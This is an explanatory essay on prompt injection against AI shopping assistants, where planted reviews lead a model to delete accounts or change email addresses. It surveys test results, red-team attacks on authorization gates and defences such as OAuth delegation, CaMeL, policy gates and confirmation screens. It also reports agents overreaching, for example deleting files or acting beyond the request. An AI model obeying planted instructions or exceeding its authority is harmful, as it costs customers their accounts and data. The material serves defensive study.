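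Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that how well a model resists attack depends heavily on which model is attacking. They built 100 scenarios and had teams of AI agents attack each one, sharing notes and seeing a score after every try. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, the newer Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios through the first 150 tries. When Argon was also the attacker, it resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 tries and in 66 after the full 320. Three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, resisted in only 1 to 5 scenarios after 150 tries.

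The attackers tried to trigger harmless calls unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a blood pressure reading. Kurakin and colleagues chose these calls so that a model couldn't pass the test merely by recognising something dangerous. They also switched off Google's defences outside the model. A model may well be more suspicious of a deletion than of a blood pressure entry, but changing an account's email address looks as ordinary as recording a reading.

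The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of the Gray Swan contest between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public contest, with large prizes, that tested agents in their production form.

### What a low rate means when attackers can retry

An attacker whose review fails can post another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

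1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Anthropic measured a rate of *p* = 0.56% for Opus 5 in coding tasks. At that rate, 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 67% of the time. In the test, 200 attempts per scenario succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios, or 32.5%. The other published results show the same pattern. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat.

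| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | At least one success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
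| Claude Opus 5, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, no safeguards | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% | 67% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models, but they do show that attempts aren't independent. In some scenarios every attempt fails, while in others attempts succeed repeatedly, and averaging over such a mixture always produces a lower figure than the formula gives. This resembles tau-bench's pass^k, where very different agents can have the same average. A shop doesn't know which kind of scenario it has built. If its jacket page is one of the weak ones, the average rate will badly understate its risk.

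Anthropic notes that real attackers usually can't practise against the system they want to attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But practising is easier when the target is a shop open to the public. In PortSwigger's lab, for example, the student tested the planted review on their own account before using it against Carlos. Companies can watch for failed tool calls, which David C suggests may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

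Planting a review also gives an attacker repeated attempts without further work, since the assistant reads the review again for each customer who asks about the product. If 10,000 customers ask and the model follows the review's instructions 0.2% of the time, the shop should expect 20 deleted accounts, whether or not the attempts are independent.

Resistance to injection is still worth having, and it has improved. In the coding test, the rate fell from 7.03% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5, a large cut in *p*(*c*) in the sum above. But a perfect score on these tests wouldn't have stopped the Instagram takeovers, which involved no planted text, and it wouldn't stop a model from choosing the wrong Alice Martin.

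### Is this only ordinary access control?

A security engineer might object that none of this is new. Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988, and the principle of checking every access goes back at least to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, which Mellafe Zuvic cites. Web developers have long known to compare a record's owner with the logged-in user. On this view, the shop needs competent access control, and discussing language models only distracts from that.

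The objection is largely right about the remedy. The comparison that protects Bob's account from Alice's session is one line of ordinary code, and it would be the same if a button had triggered the deletion. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim to have invented per-call authorization.

A language model changes which calls a developer has to worry about. In a conventional online shop, the code that displays a review never calls the code that deletes an account, and a programmer can confirm this by reading it. Once a model can both read reviews and delete accounts, any text it reads may lead to any call it can make. Missing checks that were harmless in an internal tool like the Debug SQL API then become urgent to fix.

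Parameterised queries remove the cause of SQL injection, and Hardy's capabilities do much the same for his compiler. David C knows of no equivalent repair for language models, so he calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". He wrote his statement partly because he had seen experienced web security people assume that prompt injection was the same problem as SQL injection, which could leave them waiting for a fix that never comes. SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards safer defaults, and he fears a similar wave of breaches from assistants that companies build without considering this risk.

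Good access control limits a planted review to the account of whoever is logged in, but it doesn't check whether that customer wanted the account deleted, which is the gap Carlos's case exposed.

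## Checking each call outside the model

A shop can put four kinds of control between the model's tool call and its customer database. It can take the account from the session, use the customer's own credential, check the call against rules that the model can't change, or track where each instruction and value came from. The later controls take more work to build, and none of the four stops every failure described so far.

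### The account from the session

The session form described earlier is the simplest of the four because the model never supplies the account and the shop doesn't need a list of rules.

Some customers have more than one account, such as a buyer who orders for herself and for her company. The tool can still keep account numbers away from the model by offering it labels:

```python
def edit_email(session, label, new_email):
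    account_id = session.accounts[label]  # error if the session has no such label
    db.set_email(account_id, new_email)
```

The model chooses between "home" and "work" and may confuse the two, but no label leads to Bob's account.

A tool without an account argument can also change the wrong account. If Alice asks the assistant to change Bob's email address, the model may call `edit_email` anyway, and the software will put Bob's new address on Alice's account instead. The tool should return the name of the account it changed so that the assistant can tell her.

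The session form still leaves the model to fill in `new_email`, and it doesn't suit help desks or customers who can't log in. If the function uses a service account, a bug in it could also affect any customer's record.

### The requester's own credential

The shop can limit the harm from such bugs by giving the tool Alice's own credential. The service that stores the accounts can then refuse a request for Bob's record.

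Alice's login gives the chat software a token, but that token may allow everything she can do in the shop. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to a user's account, has an extension for trading such a token for a narrower one, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *RFC 8693*. For Alice's email change, the trade would work as follows:

1. The chat software sends Alice's token to an authorization server, a program that issues tokens. This is the subject token, and it represents the person for whom the software is asking.
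2. The software can add an actor token, which represents the assistant that will act for her.
3. The software names the service it wants to call and the permissions, called scopes, that it needs there.
4. The authorization server checks the request and issues a new token, which in the standard's own example lasts one minute.
5. The tool presents the new token to the accounts service.

Without its issuer and expiry time, the new token might contain this:

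```json
{
  "aud": "https://accounts.shop.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "shop-assistant" },
  "scope": "email:change"
}
```

The audience, `aud`, is the service that may accept the token. The subject, `sub`, is Alice, and the actor, `act`, is the assistant. Jones and colleagues call this delegation, because the assistant keeps its own identity while it represents Alice. Under impersonation, the token names only Alice, so the accounts service can't distinguish her from the assistant. Delegation suits the shop better because the accounts service can refuse deletions whenever the actor is the assistant. Its log will also record which changes the assistant made, though not whether Alice or a reviewer wrote the instruction.

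Developers can easily request more access than the software needs, because a token covers every combination of the services and scopes in the request. If the software requests "read" and "delete" for both the orders service and the accounts service, it is requesting four rights. These include the right to delete the account, even if the software only needed to delete a draft order.

The exchange also doesn't ensure that cancelling the old token cancels the new one. Unless the shop builds that in, the assistant can keep using the new token after Alice withdraws her permission, much as Beede's test assistant kept its access to GitHub. A one-minute lifetime keeps that period short.

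The token in this example lets the assistant change Alice's address to any value, and a help desk employee's token has to cover every customer the employee serves.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many assistants reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which each tool provider runs an MCP server. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current rules on credentials, which date from July 28, 2026, and build on OAuth. Authorization is optional, but servers that communicate over the web should follow these rules if they support it. A server that runs as a local program should instead take its credentials from the settings of the machine it runs on, and those credentials can be as broad as the token in the PocketOS case.

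The strictest rules limit where a token is valid. The chat software must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject any token issued for another server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server must also never pass on the token it receives. If the shop's MCP server needs to call a delivery company, it must get a separate token for that company. Otherwise, the delivery company would hold a token it could use to act as Alice in the shop.

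The rules on scopes are softer. The software should request only the permissions it needs, and a server that receives too weak a token should reply with the scopes that are missing. The software then requests a new token with the old and new scopes together:

*S*ₙₑw = *S*ₒₗd ∪ *S*ᵣₑquᵢᵣₑd.

This saves the customer from repeated login screens, but the assistant's permissions grow during the conversation. If Alice changes her email address and then asks about an umbrella, the assistant reads strangers' reviews while it still has permission to change her address. Under David C's rule of thumb, that a model's privileges should drop when it reads someone else's text, the assistant would lose that permission when it reads the reviews.

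*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the July changes as clarifications of established OAuth practice, not new ideas. For example, when a response names the authorization server that sent it, the software must now check that name. Such checks help prevent the wrong party from getting a token, but none of them examines the value of `new_email`.

Many live MCP servers also don't follow the rules. Zhou and colleagues examined 7,973 of them and found that over 40% offered tools with no authentication (cited in Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026, *Delegation Without Trust*). They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

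### Rules that the model can't change

To restrict argument values, the shop needs per-call authorization, which it can build as a gate between the model and its tools. ScopeGate, which Mellafe Zuvic built alongside his audit of the frameworks, compares each call with a policy in five stages:

| Stage | What must be true | Example of a refused call |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | the policy has a rule for this tool | a tool with a misspelled name |
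| Permitted values | each restricted argument is on its list | a payout to `acct_ATTACKER_999` |
| Money limit | the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling | a refund above the ceiling |
| Protection against repeats | a call that needs a unique request key has one | a payment without a key |
| Default denial | every earlier stage has passed without an error | a call whose malformed argument causes an error |

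The request key lets a payment service detect when the same request arrives twice. In the published algorithm, ScopeGate only checks that the key is present, so the service behind the tool still has to detect any repeats.

An early version of ScopeGate refused an amount *a* only if *a* > ceiling. That comparison is false when *a* is NaN ("not a number"), a special value in computing, so the gate let NaN through. ScopeGate now allows an amount only if 0 ≤ *a* ≤ ceiling is true, and NaN fails that test. A gate is safer if it refuses calls by default and allows only those that pass a check.

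Mellafe Zuvic also requires that no part of the policy come from a model, even in a developer's draft, and that the policy stay fixed during a conversation. If the model could add accounts to the list of permitted payees, an attacker could plant an instruction to add their own account and then send money to it.

In the shop, the list for `account_id` would contain only the accounts in the current session. A single list for all customers wouldn't protect Bob's account, because his number would be on it. `new_email` is harder to check because the shop has never seen Alice's new address. The shop could have her type it into a form outside the chat and allow only that address. This would break the rule that the policy stays fixed but still serve the rule's purpose, because the model couldn't write to the list. However, the assistant would save Alice very little work if she had to fill in a form.

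### How much ScopeGate's tests show

Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 fixed ways around ScopeGate, such as putting invisible characters in an account name, and it allowed none of them. He then had a model, GLM-5.2, attack it for 40 rounds and gave the model the reason for each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorized attempts, all of which ScopeGate refused, along with 9 malformed attempts and 2 harmless calls, which ScopeGate allowed. In ten ordinary cases, five with each of two cheap models, ScopeGate refused nothing by mistake.

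These samples are small. A gate that let through 10% of such attacks would still refuse 29 in a row about one time in twenty, and a gate that wrongly refused 26% of ordinary calls would allow ten in a row about as often. The evidence is weaker than these calculations suggest, because they treat the attempts as independent and random, while the attacks came from one author and one model.

A larger test of the same kind would mostly show whether the code implements the policy correctly. Checking an account against a list is simple, and a correct program will refuse an unlisted account every time, but getting the list right is harder. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a similar gate with a strict list of known payees blocked every payment to an attacker's account in AgentDojo's banking tasks. It also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from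 100% to 80%. Both models in this test resisted the attacks without the gate, so the gate reduced task completion with no measured benefit.

*NOMOS* (2026) turns written company policies into such gates and shows the opposite problem, in which harmful calls satisfy the rules. In AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, attacks succeeded between 44% and 71% of the time without a gate. With the gate, none of the attacks that the benchmark counts led to a malicious change in those tasks. But planted instructions still diverted some payments to payees already on the list, and in nine of the benchmark's office cases, a deletion the attacker had ordered went ahead. AgentDojo's score reflected neither problem, so a shop that looked only at the score could miss the failure that made Carlos lose his account.

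### Rules written for a single request

A fixed policy has to allow everything that any customer might reasonably ask for. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write a policy for each request. If Carlos asks whether the leather jacket is waterproof, the policy might allow only the product search. Even if the planted review then led the assistant to call `delete_account`, Progent would block the call, because it blocks any call that no rule allows.

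Some requests need tools that nobody can foresee. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks turn out to be summarizing recent mail and posting the summary to the user's Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes a narrower policy that allows messages only to that name. The agent then encounters another email, planted by an attacker, with instructions to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

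To decide which updates to accept, Progent uses a solver, an ordinary program that can compare two sets of logical rules exactly. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Any policy update that allows a new call needs approval, even if it only replaces Alice's address with a thief's. The planted email may lead the model to propose an update that allows `send_email`, but the solver will detect that the update adds a permission.

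On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Developers can have the system refuse every expansion of the policy, accept every one, or ask a person. Refusing them all would block the user's to-do list, while accepting them all would let the planted email through.

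*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent depends on a model to filter malicious instructions out of tool results. The solver largely addresses this problem, as long as whoever approves expansions of the policy refuses the bad ones, but it can't correct a first policy that is too broad. Mellafe Zuvic's ban on policies written by a model avoids that risk and suits a shop with two account tools. An assistant that handles whatever arrives in someone's inbox would need either something like Progent or a very permissive fixed policy.

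In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) object both to handwritten policies, which require security expertise, and to relying on a model to confine an agent. MiniScope uses OAuth scopes instead. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope orders scopes by which ones contain others, gives each a weight, and calculates the sufficient set with the lowest total weight.

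The costs matter because comparing scopes by containment doesn't always identify a single smallest one. To find a delivery date, an assistant could use permission to read all of Alice's orders or permission to read and edit a single order. Neither contains the other, so somebody has to decide which is worse to grant. A scope for changing an email address also usually doesn't specify the new address, a gap that ScopeGate's lists can close.

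### Where an instruction came from

Carlos's session, his own token and a fixed ownership rule would all allow the deletion called for in the planted review. Surapani and colleagues use two separate graphs to explain what these checks miss. One records who passed authority to whom, from Carlos to the assistant to the tool. The other records where information came from, including the path from the reviewer through the product tool to the model. They argue that software should check both graphs at each tool call.

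CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the second approach. It builds on Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the plan.

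For Carlos's question, the plan could look like this:

```python
product = get_product("leather jacket")
answer = quarantined_model("Is this jacket waterproof?", product)
reply(answer)
```

The review is inside `product`, which the privileged model never receives. Whatever instructions the review contains, the plan has no call to `delete_account`, and the quarantined model can't add one. At worst, Carlos gets a false answer about the jacket.

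Fixing the plan doesn't protect the values within it. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to change her email to the address in a letter she has forwarded to the shop:

```python
letter = get_forwarded_letter()
address = quarantined_model("Find the new email address", letter)
edit_email(address)
```

The plan has to call `edit_email` here, and whoever wrote the letter can influence the address. CaMeL's interpreter therefore attaches tags to every value that record its sources and who may read it. A value inherits the sources of everything that went into it:

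sources(*y*) = sources(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(*x*ₙ).

Before running `edit_email`, the interpreter gives the address and its labels to a policy, which can refuse an address that came from a letter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a quarantined model takes a recipient's address from an email and the address keeps its untrusted label when it is passed to the sending tool. The labeling is conservative. If the quarantined model reads Alice's note together with ten reviews, the address it returns also carries the reviewers' labels, even if it copied the address from her note.

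Source tracking also has limits. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that untrusted data can still affect which branch of a plan the software takes. If Alice writes "cancel my order if the reviews are bad", a single false review could trigger the cancellation. The privileged model also treats everything Alice types as trusted, so CaMeL alone doesn't stop her from asking for Bob's account. CaMeL also has trouble with requests such as "do what this email says", because the privileged model has to write the plan without reading the email.

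### CaMeL's security and its cost

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of ordinary tasks. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) reports a much larger drop in ordinary tasks completed. With Qwen-turbo, CaMeL raised security from 92.6% to 100%, stopping two more of the 27 attacks, but ordinary tasks completed fell from 20 of 97 (20.6%) to 11 (11.3%).

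Qwen-turbo did poorly even without a defence, and a weak model may struggle to write a working plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models and found that their extended version of CaMeL tended to reduce performance less in more capable models, and only modestly in the strongest. Both studies involve some conflict of interest, since Ilia Shumailov worked on CaMeL as well as the Peters-Gill study, and *The Granularity Mismatch* promotes a competing system, PACT. Still, their findings are consistent with the explanation that how much CaMeL reduces performance depends heavily on how well the model can plan.

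PACT tries to prevent fewer ordinary tasks from being completed by treating arguments differently according to their role. For example, text from a stranger may be used in the body of a message but not to set its recipient. On three stronger models, PACT matched CaMeL's 100% security and completed 38% to 46% of ordinary tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. However, when the source of an argument is unclear, PACT uses a language model to classify it, so part of the protection again depends on a model's judgement.

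CaMeL can trace where a value came from because its interpreter handles every step. In an ordinary assistant, one model reads everything and writes the arguments, so a separate program would have to infer a value's source by comparing texts. *AGATE* (2026), which tested provenance checks on 153 recorded attack chains, identifies two difficulties with such comparisons. The model may rewrite a value so that it no longer matches its source, or it may reuse outside text for a legitimate reason. If a review contained Alice's real address, a simple comparison could wrongly attribute the address to the reviewer.

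### Delegation through several agents

Some companies divide the work among several agents, so that one talks to Alice and passes account changes to another. The second agent should never receive more authority than the first one held:

*G*₀ ⊇ *G*₁ ⊇ *G*₂,

where *G*₀ is what Alice has permitted and each later *G* is what the next agent receives. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), the software sets an upper limit for the whole task before any agent has read outside text, and every later agent draws its permissions from within that limit.

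Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program that issues a narrower token at each step and checks every tool call. They simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker controls a secondary agent. The attacker could reach all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment when agents passed on a broad token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The 8,100 mostly reflects how large they made the environment, while the broker's figure depends only on the task. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they haven't yet tested the broker with a live model. The broker also can't prevent misuse of a permission that the task needs. For example, an agent assigned to change Alice's email address must have permission to change it, so an attacker who plants a false address could get the agent to enter that one instead.

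The standards for such chains are still incomplete. Under Jones and colleagues' rules, a token can list every agent that has handled a request, but a service may base its decision only on the subject and the current actor. In an April draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) adds that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent these relationships across different kinds of token.

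Source labels can also be lost when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and asked the first to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The second agent fetched the applicants' records, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent treated the records as untrusted, but it put the summary into its written request to the third agent. The third agent took the whole request as its user's instruction, so it included the email in its plan.

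They fixed this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own copy of CaMeL, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The staged attack shows that the gap exists, but the 0.2% rate suggests that the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited it.

### One email change under each control

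The table below shows calls to `edit_email` during Alice's session. Each call includes the account as an argument unless the session supplies it. Alice's account is 1041 and Bob's is 1042. The fixed rule requires `account_id` to match the session's account. Source tracking requires `new_email` to come from Alice but doesn't check who owns the account.

| Failure and proposed call | Account from the session | Alice's own token | Fixed rule | Source tracking |
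|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection: a review orders `edit_email(1041, "thief@mail.example")` | passes | passes | passes | stops it, because the address came from a review |
| Confused deputy: Alice requests `edit_email(1042, "alice@new.example")` | protects Bob, but may change Alice's address | stops it | stops it | passes, because Alice wrote the request |
| Mistake: the model uses Bob's number for Alice's request, giving the same call | changes Alice's account, as she asked | stops it | stops it | passes, because the address is Alice's |
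| Mistake: the model picks her sister's address, `edit_email(1041, "sister@mail.example")` | passes | passes | passes | passes, because Alice mentioned that address |

No check catches the sister's address, because nothing in the shop's records shows that Alice meant a different one.

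## Confirmation, notice and reversal

Alice knows that she meant her own address and not her sister's, so the shop can ask her to confirm before it makes the change. Asking for confirmation can also protect Carlos from a planted review, but it won't protect Bob from a requester who wants Bob's account deleted, because that requester will approve the deletion. The shop still needs per-call authorization to prevent that.

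### A confirmation that the model can't write or answer

Suppose the system message tells the model to check with customers before it deletes anything, and `delete_account` takes an argument called `confirmed`. After reading the planted review, the model writes "Shall I go ahead and take care of that for you?" Carlos thinks it is offering to look up the jacket's material and types "yes". The model could also skip the question and fill in `confirmed=True`, especially if the review claims that the customer has already agreed. As with `identity_verified`, the software would check only the value the model wrote.

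A better confirmation comes from the shop's application, which displays it outside the chat:

```
Delete this shop account?

A confirmation screen can help a user catch an unintended account deletion before it happens. For example, it could show that the account to be deleted is carlos@mail.example, that the user will lose 14 past orders, 2 saved addresses and $12.50 in credit, and that logging in within 30 days will restore the account. It could also show the user's message, "Is the leather jacket waterproof?", so the user can see that they didn't ask for a deletion.

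[Keep my account]     [Delete my account]
```

The application takes these details from the session, the database and the chat record, so the model can't reword them. The screen includes Carlos's own message to make the mismatch easy to notice. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar screen that repeats the user's original restriction word for word. The software in that paper also describes the pending action from its own record of events, never from the agent's account.

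The model can request a deletion, but only the button can complete it:

```python
def request_deletion(session):              # the model can call this
    pending.create("delete", session.account_id)

def on_delete_button(session, pending_id):  # only the button calls this
    action = pending.take(pending_id, session)  # error if used or expired
    schedule_deletion(action.account_id)
```

The second function uses the stored account number, so the model can't substitute another account after Carlos has seen the screen. For a help desk employee, the screen should also show a detail, such as an email address, that distinguishes between two customers called Alice Martin. OWASP suggests putting the approval step inside the tool or in the system behind it.

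A shop's chat model can't click a confirmation button, but an assistant that operates the customer's browser can, and so can malicious code in an unsafe chat window like the one in PortSwigger's lab. In those cases the approval has to come from outside the browser, such as from an app on Carlos's phone. An emailed code isn't enough if the assistant can also read his email.

### Codes and notices for email changes and password resets

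A click in Alice's session isn't enough to confirm a change to her login details, because someone else may be using her phone. A customer who is locked out also has no session to click in. The shop therefore needs confirmation through contact details it already has for Alice.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for government systems, but a shop can also follow them. One account recovery method they permit is to send a code to a recovery address that the customer has already set up. The code must have at least six digits or the equivalent, and the service must limit the number of guesses. The code can remain valid for at most 10 minutes if sent by text message or voice call, and for at most 24 hours if sent by email. The address must already be on file because, as in the Telegram video, a code sent to an address that the requester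 supplies doesn't prove that they own the account.

Before a service adds a recovery address, NIST generally requires it to send a confirmation code to that address and get the code back from the customer. This would catch the mistake over the sister's address, because Alice wouldn't have the code. It wouldn't stop a thief who adds his own address, because he would receive the code, so the shop should also ask for a code sent to a contact already on file.

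The customer should type both codes into a form that the model can't fill in. Otherwise, a thief who had planted his address in one review could plant the confirmation code in another. He would have 24 hours to do this, which gives him a fair chance that the assistant would read it in time.

NIST also requires a notice whenever someone recovers an account or adds a new way to log in. The service must send it to every notification address on file and tell the recipient whom to contact if they didn't make the change. Postal addresses are usually exempt, but the service must also send a letter if the only other address is the one that received the recovery code. If that address is an email account, a thief who controls it could delete the notice before the owner saw it.

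The same reasoning applies to an email change, though NIST doesn't include one in its examples of events that require a notice. If the shop sends the notice only to the new address, it goes to whoever made the change. The shop should save the old address before overwriting it, send a notice there, and offer a way to dispute the change.

Under these rules, Instagram's recovery system would have checked that an address was already on the account before sending it a reset link, a check it lacked. The owner would also have received a notice of the recovery, though perhaps only after a stranger had used the link.

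### Marking dangerous tools

An application that connects to many companies' tools needs a way to tell which calls require confirmation. The Model Context Protocol gives tool providers four optional true-or-false labels for this purpose. One of them, `destructiveHint`, indicates whether a tool's changes may destroy something or only add to it. If the provider leaves out all four labels, the application should assume that the tool may make destructive changes.

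OpenAI has a similar label, `x-openai-isConsequential`, which the developer sets for each operation that ChatGPT can call. OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* describes its effects:

| Value | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|
| `true` | asks before every call and doesn't offer "always allow" |
| `false` | offers an "always allow" button |
| missing | treats GET requests as `false` and all others as `true` |

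GET is the type of web request meant for reading data, so the default is usually sensible. But if a developer used a GET request for account deletion and left out the label, ChatGPT would give users the option to turn off confirmation for deletions. Microsoft uses the same label in Microsoft 365 Copilot and lets developers write the text of the confirmation. It advises them to set the label to `true` for any action with side effects in another system.

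A tool provider can label a deletion tool as read-only, by mistake or on purpose, so the application should treat the protocol's labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted provider. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) writes that the labels "aren't enforcement" and recommends technical controls, such as sandboxing, for anyone who needs a guarantee. The shop avoids this problem if it writes both the tool and the chat application, but the label still only determines whether a confirmation question appears. The shop's server would carry out a deletion requested by another program that ignored the label.

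Agreeing on what the labels should be is also hard. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes by how reversible their effects are. When they translated the protocol's labels into the same classes, the two classifications differed for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Their own classifications are only drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI system, he agreed with 75.

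### How often people approve, and what they notice

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding tool accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most of the requested commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading the requests.

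To test whether people catch dangerous permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. During each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check.

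*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people who don't work in software. One group of 34 had to approve or deny each of 18 actions during a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants approved these 40.3% of the time. Twelve participants let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. Some of the extra actions may have been welcome, since 30 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Participants spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

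Hossain and colleagues tested how the content of a request affects decisions. They assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four kinds of approval screen, and each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless actions:

| What the screen showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
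| Original instructions and full event log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Participants who saw the short description also understood the actions least, with 57.1% accuracy on the comprehension measure, compared with 81.7% for those who saw the last screen. The adjusted difference in harmful approvals between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer approvals to 3.8 points more. The analysis wasn't preregistered. Half of the actions were harmful, far more than a customer would normally see, which may have made participants more suspicious.

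Many of the harmful actions in this study looked harmless on their own. In one example, the assistant sends an approved auditor a file containing raw invoice data that the user had said not to share. Deleting an account after a question about a jacket should be easier to recognise as harmful, so the shop may get better results than in this study.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of actual damage to files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. Some reports involved both problems.

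### Interruptions and protection

Asking users to confirm every action may teach them to approve without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Users can also avoid the requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions in its coding tool started in a mode that skips them.

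Fewer requests don't always lead to better decisions, however. In another of Yan's groups, 35 participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including deletion. They saw an average of 10.9 requests and blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, while the group that decided on every action saw 18 requests and blocked 59.6%. The 35 participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of them later and without random assignment, and didn't establish why the group approved so many.

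The best balance probably depends on how rare and how serious an action is. The shop doesn't need a confirmation for a product search. Customers seldom delete their accounts, so even a 33-second confirmation would take little of their time. Suppose a planted review led the model to propose deleting 20 accounts. If customers approved these deletions as often as volunteers shown the short description approved harmful actions, the shop would lose 11 accounts. At the approval rate for the last screen, it would lose about five.

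ChatGPT lets users choose when it asks for confirmation before acting. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the settings range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", and intermediate settings skip the prompt only for reading or only for low-risk actions. OpenAI gives deleting a record and changing account settings as examples of actions that may need additional review.

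A second model can also check the calls. Anthropic's automated check receives the user's messages and the proposed calls but not the results that tools return, so a planted review can't influence it directly. In Carlos's case, it would receive a question about a jacket followed by a proposed account deletion. Anthropic designed the check partly for cases in which the user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name, a mistake similar to choosing the wrong Alice Martin.

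The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. In an earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. The same error might occur if Alice writes "take me off your list" and the model proposes a call to delete her account. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

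### Delayed deletion and recovery periods

If Carlos approves the deletion without reading the screen, a delay can still save his account. The shop can disable the account immediately, keep its data for 30 days, and erase it only if he hasn't restored the account by then. Every way of deleting an account needs this delay. Railway learned this when PocketOS lost data through an old endpoint that didn't have one. The model also shouldn't have a tool that ends the recovery period early.

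Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever made the change already has the access to restore that state without anyone else's intervention.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

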